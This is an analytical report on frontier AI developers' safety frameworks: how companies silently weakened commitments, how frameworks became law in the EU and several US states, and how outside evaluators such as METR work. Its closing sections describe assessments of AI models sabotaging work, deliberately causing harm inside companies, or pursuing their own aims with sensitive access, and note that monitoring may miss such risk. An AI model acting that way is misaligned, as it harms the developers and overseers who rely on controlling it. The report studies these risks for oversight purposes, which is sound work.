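|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
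| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | Itemised | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions | None | 88 | – | – | 65% |

Across the eight revisions with an account, 252 of 392 material changes (64 per cent, 95 per cent confidence interval 59 to 69) were silent on the strict reading, and 118 (30 per cent, 26 to 35) were silent on the lenient reading. These rates depend partly on how finely the text is divided, because a company that loosens three related promises and mentions none of them adds three silent changes. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of commitments, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent.

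Zhu also found that 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments, or 75 per cent (70 to 80), weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's revision. Counting every addition as a strengthening lowers the share to 48 per cent. Neither percentage shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because both count the loss of a promise to pause the same as a move to less frequent reviews.

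Companies were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings (28 of 54). On the lenient reading, the shares were nearly equal, at 33 and 30 per cent. Companies therefore mentioned both kinds of change about equally often, but were more likely to be vague about weakenings.

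The gap is in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, though some of these comparisons involve very few cases. OpenAI strengthened only two commitments, and Anthropic strengthened only four in version 3.0. Zhu's significance test for the gap (p = 0.022) also assumes the changes are independent, although changes in the same revision share an author and an announcement.

#### Who did the coding

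A language model from Anthropic's Claude family first coded the 710 commitments. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and checked the results with repeated runs and two other Claude models. No second person coded the data, and Zhu, who held the hypothesis, also wrote the coding rules and settled disputes. Models from one family may misread text in the same ways, and some of the documents they coded were Anthropic's own.

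The second coders agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and which outcome it had, scoring at least 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On whether the company had announced the change, they scored only about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. The lenient rate is especially sensitive to judgement. It fell from 53 to 30 per cent after Zhu re-examined disputed cases, mostly because many changes were reclassified from silent to partly announced, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent. The finding that most changes to existing commitments weakened them is therefore better supported than any exact figure for how often changes were silent.

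Zhu did not compare the frameworks with other industries' standards, so it is unclear whether 64 per cent is unusually high. Chemical companies or banks might do no better when they revise their own codes.

### Promises that became looser

Stelling and colleagues had noticed the same pattern on a smaller scale when xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while the team was scoring them. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts try to break its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give such experts, or government agencies, unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed its promise to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases to a statement that it "may" do so.

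Google DeepMind's version 2.0 listed the evidence the company would use to monitor released models, such as misuse incidents and the results of continued testing. Version 3.0 replaces that list with only the phrase "post-market monitoring". It also replaces three named councils with an "appropriate governance function" and lets the company consider competitors' risks when deciding on deployment. Both companies lost points on the relevant criteria.

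A small wording change removed the numerical example and the dated baseline from Google DeepMind's threshold for automating AI research. In version 2.0, AI progress had to be "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, it has to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company's announcement described its threshold definitions as "sharpened", so Zhu coded the change as partly announced.

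The "2x" was only an example, but it gave outsiders a number to argue about. Removing the dates may matter more, since "historical rates" could come to include years in which AI had already sped up research. The older threshold also covered a model that *could* be used to accelerate progress this much, whereas the newer one applies only once somebody has used a model that way.

xAI gave up a number too. Until June 2026 it would deploy a system only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The new version asks whether the company judges each risk acceptable.

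Zhu's study partly depends on Stelling and colleagues' study, because Zhu used several of their examples to calibrate the coding rules. Stelling and colleagues cite Anthropic's version 3.0 as proof that a company can loosen its framework openly, since Anthropic published extensive reasons. Zhu, however, counted 27 unmentioned changes in that version, so a company can justify its main decision thoroughly and still leave readers unaware of many other changes.

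### Two explanations for the silence

Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. One is structural secrecy, an idea Diane Vaughan developed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of how NASA came to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Specialists in a large organisation each see their own part of the work, so nobody sees how many small departures from the rules have accumulated. On this account, the people who write a changelog would describe the changes they set out to make and overlook other commitments that changed along the way. Such omissions should be patchy, but there is no reason to expect them to involve weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones.

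Decoupling, the gap between what an organisation displays and what it does, would bias what companies disclose. A company that wants to look responsible will publicise new safeguards and say less about those it has relaxed.

Zhu finds some support for both selective attention and decoupling. A third of material changes were partly announced, often because the company named only a general class of commitments, which fits the idea that people think about a revision theme by theme. The difference in how companies announced weakenings and strengthenings fits decoupling. But Zhu does not infer intent, and allows that changelog writers may simply be proud of the new measures. Selective attention could then produce the bias without any wish to look good, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

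Companies disclosed some of the most embarrassing changes. Anthropic wrote at length about abandoning its pause, and Meta listed its retreat from "Do not release". On the strict reading, companies were silent about 78 per cent of changes to governance provisions, the highest share of any category, and 53 per cent of changes to what they would do after a worrying test result. Zhu draws no conclusion from differences between categories, but a company managing its image would gain more by hiding changes to how it responds to test results than changes to governance.

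As a counterexample, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, published in October 2024, dropped the passage from the first version that Hubinger had cited as a "very clear" commitment to pause. Zhu found that a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" had replaced it, and found nothing in Anthropic's account of version 2.0 that identified this change. Anthropic did keep a narrower promise to pause training, which lasted until 2026. People who relied on the original wording could easily have believed for another sixteen months that it still applied.

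### Loosening as learning

A company may also loosen a rule because experience has shown it to be a bad one. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. The company later extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which keeps the entries for earlier versions. It also dropped a fixed safety margin meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale, because nobody could yet predict confidently how large the margin should be.

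Both reasons are plausible. Loosening a framework can even reduce decoupling by bringing the text closer to what the company does. GovAI made this point in favour of version 3.0.

Even so, a company that revises its own rules can choose the lessons that suit it. On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers those protections had to withstand, where previously it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It published a redline and gave its reasons, including that few employees could steal a model and that the main weapons risk came from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards. The reasoning may be sound, but Anthropic lowered the standard at about the time it had to meet it. Outsiders can therefore see exactly what changed without being able to tell whether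 the company had learned something or needed an easier standard.

Learning explains why companies weaken their rules better than it explains why they don't announce the changes. A company that has found a better rule has good reason to announce it, as Anthropic did with its testing interval. Experience should also lead companies to tighten rules that prove too weak. OpenAI's rewrite of its framework after the Hugging Face breach will be a useful case, but Zhu's corpus does not include it.

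### Changelogs and redlines

Zhu had expected itemised changelogs to disclose much more than prose announcements. The strict rates were 61 and 70 per cent, but with eight revisions the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Longer accounts did not clearly disclose more either. Silence tended to fall as the number of separate items rose (rank correlation −0.58, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship).

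That result is weak, because the correlation shrinks to −0.13 if one divides the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover. Zhu contrasts Microsoft, which published six items for 21 material changes and had a strict rate of 86 per cent, with OpenAI, which published twelve for 42 and had a rate of 57 per cent. Both companies published one item for every 3.5 changes, so that ratio cannot explain the difference in their rates. How specific each item was may matter more.

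A redline shows every change to the text. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions, including version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026. Anthropic described that revision as two minor updates that did not significantly change the policy's substance, along with smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu traced 61 commitments through the revision and found five material changes. Four weakened a commitment and one added a new commitment. All five appear in the redline, but a reader relying only on Anthropic's written summaries would have missed two of them on the strict reading and one on the lenient reading.

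But a redline does not show which edits matter. This one has fifteen marked passages, six of them purely editorial, and Anthropic never stated the direction of two of the five material changes. Anthropic published no redline for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite. Almost every line would have been marked, and readers would have had to compare the two texts anyway. Zhu therefore wants companies to list each material change with its direction, which goes further than the legal duties in California and the EU to explain revisions. Anthropic already promises to record differences between versions in its changelog. The entry for version 3.4 lists five changes, most of them with reasons, while the entry for version 3.0 is two sentences and a link.

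Readers also need the old text to check a company's account of what changed. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts them. Companies had also replaced nine framework files without giving them a new version label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as the corrected spelling of a contributor's name, but by late March 2025 Meta had deleted a few words from the scope of its framework, still labelled version 1.1, so that it no longer covered models that merely matched the most capable ones.

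## How company frameworks entered laws and government agreements

Until 2025, a developer that broke its own framework, or quietly loosened it, risked little more than criticism. Four sets of rules have since given these documents legal weight: the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315. All four call for a written framework, but they differ in who may judge it and in the penalties for a breach. None of the three American laws limits how dangerous a model may be.

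### The Seoul pledge and the European Code

Governments first adopted the companies' format in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. Each signatory promised to say what level of risk it would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. METR had made the same promise central to responsible scaling policies. But the companies chose their own thresholds, and nobody could penalise them for a breach. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of American and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, suggests that the light wording reflects negotiations with AI firms in the weeks before the Seoul summit.

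The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives developers of the most capable models four extra duties: to evaluate the model, to assess and reduce its risks, to report serious incidents and to protect it against attack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European AI Office can add models below that threshold. The Act does not define a good evaluation or an adequate safeguard. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of that detail.

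Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework that covers at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. The framework defines measurable risk tiers and describes the safeguards the company will apply. For each model, the company also writes a report that applies the framework. It may go ahead with the model only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable by its own criteria.

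The attempt to get if-then commitments into regulation partly succeeded in Europe, though Drake Thomas of Anthropic thought it had failed. A signatory that finds a risk unacceptable has to hold back. The company still writes the criteria, but the AI Office can challenge them.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act binds every developer that offers such a model in the EU. A signatory can point to the Code to show that it complies, while a company that declines to sign must show this another way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

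The AI Office receives the framework unredacted. The public gets a summary only where publishing one helps to assess or reduce the risks. In Europe, a framework is therefore mainly a submission to a regulator. California made frameworks public documents and gave no regulator the job of approving them.

### California's Senate Bill 53

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and would have placed duties on computing providers and auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", and commissioned experts to advise on alternatives. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, third-party evaluation and whistleblower protection.

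In the findings of the new bill, *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature cites that report and concedes that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, a date that National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025) also gives. CSIS says the law applies from January 2027, but that is when state agencies must start reporting on it annually.

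The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can exceed the threshold after its original training ends.

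Using outside estimates from May 2026, CSIS found only three models above the computing threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. This is probably an undercount. Developers rarely publish their computing figures, and Anthropic wrote a compliance document for the California law even though none of its models are on the list.

A large developer's framework has to describe how the company approaches ten matters, including thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, the safeguards that follow from them, the security of unreleased model weights, the use of third parties, internal governance, the response to safety incidents, and risks from models that the company uses only internally. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers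 only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

Five of the nine elements in METR's catalogue have a clear counterpart among the statute's ten matters: thresholds, deployment safeguards, security for weights, accountability and updates. Each of these appears in nine to twelve of the twelve company frameworks. The other four elements, which each appear in seven to nine frameworks, have no counterpart in the statute: conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, the timing of evaluations, and drawing out a model's full abilities. California therefore asked mostly for what nearly every developer had already written, though it added some matters that are not among METR's elements, such as incident response and internal use.

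#### Fines for breaking one's own rules

The penalty clause means these frameworks can now be legally enforced. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, even if no one was harmed and no other law required what it had promised. Only the state's Attorney General can bring the case.

Suppose Company A writes that outside experts will test every new model for two weeks before release, and Company B writes that it will consult outside experts where appropriate. Both then release a model after three days of internal testing and no outside testing. Company A has broken the law, but Company B probably has not.

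The clause thus gives companies a reason to write vaguely, though the law limits this a little. A framework must address all ten matters, and a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance. But it can still weaken a strict promise if it explains why, and after that it only has to comply with the weaker version.

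The penalty is also small for companies of this size. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01 per cent of revenue, whereas the EU's maximum would be $300 million, or 3 per cent. Such a company is unlikely to hold back a model because of the fine alone, though several violations or the publicity of a lawsuit could make a breach in California more expensive.

What California can enforce also depends on which document counts as the framework. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California and other regulators. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary and could go further than the law or differ from it. The promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 was in the voluntary policy, so California could probably never have fined the company for breaking it. The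 ban on misleading statements might still apply to what a company says in its voluntary policy, but a misleading statement is harder to prove than a missed test.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. The final text uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, and drops an earlier version's ban on deploying models that posed too great a risk. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. The act also sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

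Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Its law closely tracks the definitions and structure of the other two and also stops local governments from regulating AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It goes further by making large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the penalties and start dates.

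| Rules | In force | What the developer writes | Who judges it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | A framework, and a report on each model | The European AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | A framework, a transparency report on each new model, and summaries of risks from internal use | The Attorney General, after the fact | $1 million per violation |
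| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | A framework and reports much like California's | The Attorney General and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from January 2028 | A framework and reports much like California's | Independent auditors and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The clause on outside evaluators

The three state laws differ most on audits, though each legislature considered requiring some form of outside check. California's SB 53 had no such requirement when Senator Scott Wiener introduced it. The legislature added one in July 2025 and removed it before final passage, so a Californian developer only has to disclose whether and how it used third parties. According to CSIS, New York's bill initially included the requirement, which met fierce opposition. The signed text also makes outside evaluation optional.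 NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) blames this on months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

Illinois kept its clause. The technology lobby fought that bill as well, but according to NYU Stern, Anthropic and OpenAI did not join that effort. Michigan's House Bill 4668 also has such a clause but is far from passing.

CSIS thinks the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with other states moving quickly towards a text that industry had already accepted. New York and a pending bill in Massachusetts fit this explanation. Illinois does not, because it adopted most of the Californian text but added an expensive duty that California had rejected. The support or silence of the two best-known developers may explain why Illinois differed, but one state is too little evidence to draw a conclusion.

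The European Code requires outside evaluation unless a company's model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. Even with these exceptions, industry objected that the requirement went beyond the AI Act, while Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the Code's work on reducing technical risks, said that companies should not "grade their own homework".

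These clauses require different checks: an evaluator in Europe tests what a model can do, while an auditor in Illinois examines whether the company kept its own rules. The Illinois audit does not test whether those rules are good enough, so a developer could pass it after releasing a dangerous model, provided its framework allowed the release. The law firm Cooley (2026) still sees the Illinois law as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work as intended. This should at least make decoupling harder to hide.

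CSIS notes that auditors in Illinois must report non-compliance and can face penalties if they neglect their duties. It warns that this could deter the independent researchers who do much of this work.

### What nine sets of rules have in common

CSIS compared nine instruments: the six American state bills already mentioned (including the vetoed SB 1047), the European Code's safety and security chapter, the Seoul commitments, and a transparency proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators in 2025. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce the model's risks. Most also call for security measures and whistleblower protection.

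The nine differ much more in what they apply to:

- The European threshold for the heaviest duties is 10²⁵ operations, and CSIS counted about fifteen models between that and the Californian threshold. The EU can also designate a smaller model directly. California considered a slower version of this power, in which the Attorney General would have needed new legislation, and then abandoned it.
- All the American bills cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and most cover loss of control. The EU adds dangers to society, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.
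- The current American bills define a catastrophe as more than 50 or 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes a single death, a violation of rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

A company whose model helped to manipulate voters on a large scale could therefore breach its duties in Europe, even if the model posed no catastrophic risk under SB 53.

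The nine instruments converge on four duties, which CSIS describes as an emerging consensus, but they were not written independently. Six are American state bills whose drafters borrowed from one another, one is a company's proposal, and companies negotiated the Seoul text. CSIS says that many of the same companies, academics and campaigners took part in several of these efforts. It concludes that the rules evolved together and that the EU did not simply export its model. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations, for example, came from President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023.

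The shared duties also do little to define what is safe enough. Two legislatures can require a company to assess its risks while disagreeing about which risks are too high. Provisions meant to settle that question, by banning dangerous deployments or requiring a shutdown switch, usually did not become law. CSIS observes that the strictest bills failed and the more modest ones, which mirror industry practice, became law.

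### Company practice as a source of law

Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity, in which law takes its content from company practice, predicts this kind of outcome. Karnofsky describes the same mechanism when he remarks that legislators find it much easier to require what companies already do. He meant this as a reason for companies to develop good practices early, but the mechanism also gives companies influence over the law's content.

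Several details of the American laws fit the theory. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". Illinois lets developers make some disclosures in the system cards or model cards that companies were already publishing with their models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the Illinois law encourages but does not require disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

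METR's work shows that company frameworks and government rules influence each other. In November 2025, METR (2025) published a free template for company frameworks. It draws mainly on the European Code, but also on SB 53 and *Common Elements*, METR's catalogue of existing company policies. A developer that fills in the template is using language that began in company policies and passed through the catalogue and two sets of rules. METR warned that the template was not state of the art and did not reduce risks to acceptable levels.

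The companies' compliance documents show that the law also determined some of what companies wrote. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's voluntary policy dropped cyber operations and radiological and nuclear weapons, but its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyber offence and the full range of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI added manipulation to its Frontier Governance Framework because the European Code requires it. One heading in that document uses Europe's term "systemic risk acceptance determination", and another uses California's "critical safety incident".

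Incident reporting also came largely from legislators. It is missing from the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's 2025 proposal but appears in most of the laws and bills. The Illinois audit and the EU's wider list of dangers go beyond common company practice too.

Ordinary lobbying also explains part of what happened. Edelman's theory describes companies that shape the law without having to ask, but in California and New York industry openly opposed particular clauses and the legislatures removed them. The theory explains where the format came from better than it explains why the strictest provisions were removed.

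The last stage of Edelman's process, in which judges treat the existence of a procedure as proof of fairness, took decades in employment law, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. If that stage comes, the Illinois audits could speed it up, because a judge who cannot tell whether a model was safe enough may rely on an independent auditor's confirmation that the company followed its framework.

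### "Trust but verify"

Supporters of SB 53 answer the complaint that it lets companies write their own rules by pointing to "trust but verify", an approach the *California Report* proposed. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend and develop this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment. They start from the dilemma that, because AI changes so fast, a legislature that acts before it has good evidence may lock in bad rules, while one that waits for evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

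They propose using the law to produce evidence. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the state lets them design their own safeguards and requires them to disclose what they did and why. Government bodies then check these claims, and legislators can use the results to write better rules. On this view, SB 53 is a first step, and its vagueness about acceptable risk is deliberate.

This is a reasonable defence of starting with disclosure. A state that had fixed detailed biological tests in law in 2023 would have required quick knowledge tests that were largely too easy for models by 2026. But the approach depends on verification as well as trust, and SB 53 provides much less for verification. The state receives incident reports and summaries of internal risks, and whistleblowers have protection. However, the law does not give officials the power to test a model, and the legislature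 removed the compulsory audit.

Singer and colleagues accept that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They also show how much the statute leaves to the people who implement it, including which companies it should cover, how detailed a framework has to be and how officials should sort incident reports. Requiring more detail would reduce the advantage of vague drafting, which otherwise leaves companies free to promise very little.

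Some of the people involved have since joined the AI companies or the state agency concerned. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the *California Report* and co-wrote the Carnegie study, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the study, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen, who also co-wrote the study, now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

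*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation, rejects the approach as insufficient. It argues that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. This describes the three state laws fairly but is less fair to the EU, where a signatory may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable, and a regulator can dispute that finding.

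### Federal action and proposals in 2026

The American federal government had opposed state AI laws, but it began to intervene after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026. Mythos could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House considered mandatory review before release, then chose a voluntary scheme in which participating companies give the government access to their models before release. The executive order, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, appeared on 1 June, a day before OpenAI published its own federal blueprint (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Officials finalised the testing framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders cannot see what the companies agreed to.

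The government soon acted without waiting for companies to volunteer. On 12 June it used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. It also asked OpenAI to delay the release of GPT-5.6. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls this a de facto licensing scheme. Neither action depended on a company's framework or on whether a model had crossed one of the company's thresholds. This is an important exception to Callon's theory, because a government that can stop a release by other means does not have to go through a framework.

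In Congress, however, the companies' format was still the starting point. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. Its section on frontier models uses the same core duties as the state laws, and the draft would block states from regulating AI development for three years. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026), a bill text from July, repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. It would also have licensed verification organisations assess whether a very large developer's framework is adequate for achieving "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", a task Illinois does not give its auditors.

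Developers had also begun to ask for stricter rules. Anthropic had proposed a transparency law in 2025. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company called for compulsory testing, review by at least one independent evaluator and a government power to block or delay dangerous deployments. It suggested a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, as in the EU, for companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The proposal fits Anthropic's argument in February that no company could realistically pause alone. A later Anthropic draft bill set its harm threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reported that the bill would in effect have left the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model.

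Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, also says that government testing of the most advanced models before release should be mandatory. Microsoft wants governments to set the standards and keep authority over the requirements, but advises them to build on practices already emerging in the industry. This would give company documents a large role even in a compulsory system.

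Critics of the frameworks want that role to end. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked that any federal law "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. They described recent voluntary transparency commitments as a step forward, but one limited to what the companies allowed. They wanted compulsory independent audits and asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

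Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, is having a similar debate. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's approach. They include having no definition of acceptable risk, no statutory powers to examine models, no independent checks on safety claims and no power to stop a company.

The most complete alternative to company-written rules is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November that names no author or sponsor. It would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish the levels within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks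 and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. Defence contractors that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil liability.

The proposal draws partly on American biosafety levels, as Anthropic did in 2023, but the government would set the levels instead of the developer. If Congress adopted it, officials would set their own limits and test the safeguards, which would be the strongest evidence against legal endogeneity that Edelman's theory allows for. The six-month deadline looks optimistic, because Anthropic concluded after more than two years of working with its own levels that it could not specify in advance which tests and safeguards would be enough. Federal agencies would have to solve the same problem with less experience of the models.

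## How outside evaluators were drawn in and what they depend on

Illinois auditors, European evaluators and the licensed verifiers in the Frontier Act would need to know how to examine a frontier model, or a company's claims about one. Few people outside the developers could do this in 2023. Those who can do it now learned mostly through voluntary arrangements with the companies they examine.

A capability threshold has little effect until somebody tests whether a model has crossed it. A developer can run the test itself, as OpenAI did with Astra, but then outsiders have to trust its account of the result. Outside evaluators may find that a model helps novices build a weapon, but this changes little unless somebody has to make a decision because of it. A framework connects the test to a decision because the developer has said in advance what it will do if the result is bad.

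In its earliest work, METR examined GPT-4 and Claude before their release in 2023. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it later asked people not to call this an audit. METR had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and under non-disclosure agreements it had no right or responsibility to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect the decision to release the models.

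### METR's money and access

METR proposed the first frameworks, catalogues their contents, and now reviews the statements companies make under them. It therefore has some stake in the frameworks succeeding, which makes its independence from the companies more important.

METR is funded mostly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. The UK AI Security Institute is one of its funders, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks. But developers give METR large amounts of free model use, for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. METR is more financially independent than financial auditors, who usually collect a fee from the company they audit. But it is less independent than they are when it comes to access, because a developer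 that cut it off would leave it with much less to evaluate.

METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. The policy also covers METR's non-public access and its relationships with developers. These rules probably make companies more willing to give METR access, but they prevent outsiders from counting unpublished evaluations.

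METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026 to assess whether AI agents working inside these companies might deliberately cause harm. METR tested internal models, read their written reasoning and organised its findings under means, motive and opportunity. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public text. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, no additional redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

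The pilot is a partial exception to the idea that evaluators need frameworks. METR asked all four companies its own questions, without relying on any company's thresholds. But the pilot included no promise about what a company would do if the answers were alarming.

### Whether a reviewer can disagree

METR had begun reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments before the pilot. These reviews are the best evidence of how freely an evaluator can speak when it depends on a developer for access.

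In October 2025, METR (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic shared its drafts with and without redactions, and answered questions in writing and in conversation. METR agreed with the conclusion. Both organisations revised their texts several times during the review, which probably improved them but made it harder for readers to identify METR's original objections.

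METR handled this better in 2026. Anthropic sent it a revised version of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 3 March, and METR (2026) published separate reviews of the old and new versions with an appendix on the differences. It did the same in May for Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low, and here it openly disagreed. Anthropic was expected to change its public report, but in the updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still did not think the company had adequately supported its conclusion.

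#### The October 2026 review

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has a section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, the danger that a model with access to sensitive systems pursues its own aims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and its comments led to minor changes that did not alter any conclusions.

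The evaluators' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards or its training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

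A company can truthfully report a low risk either because it has a strong model under good control or because its model is too weak to do much damage. The second kind of safety disappears as models improve, and the company may not notice if its methods would miss a rise in risk. METR agreed with Anthropic, but most of what the reviewers said went beyond that agreement.

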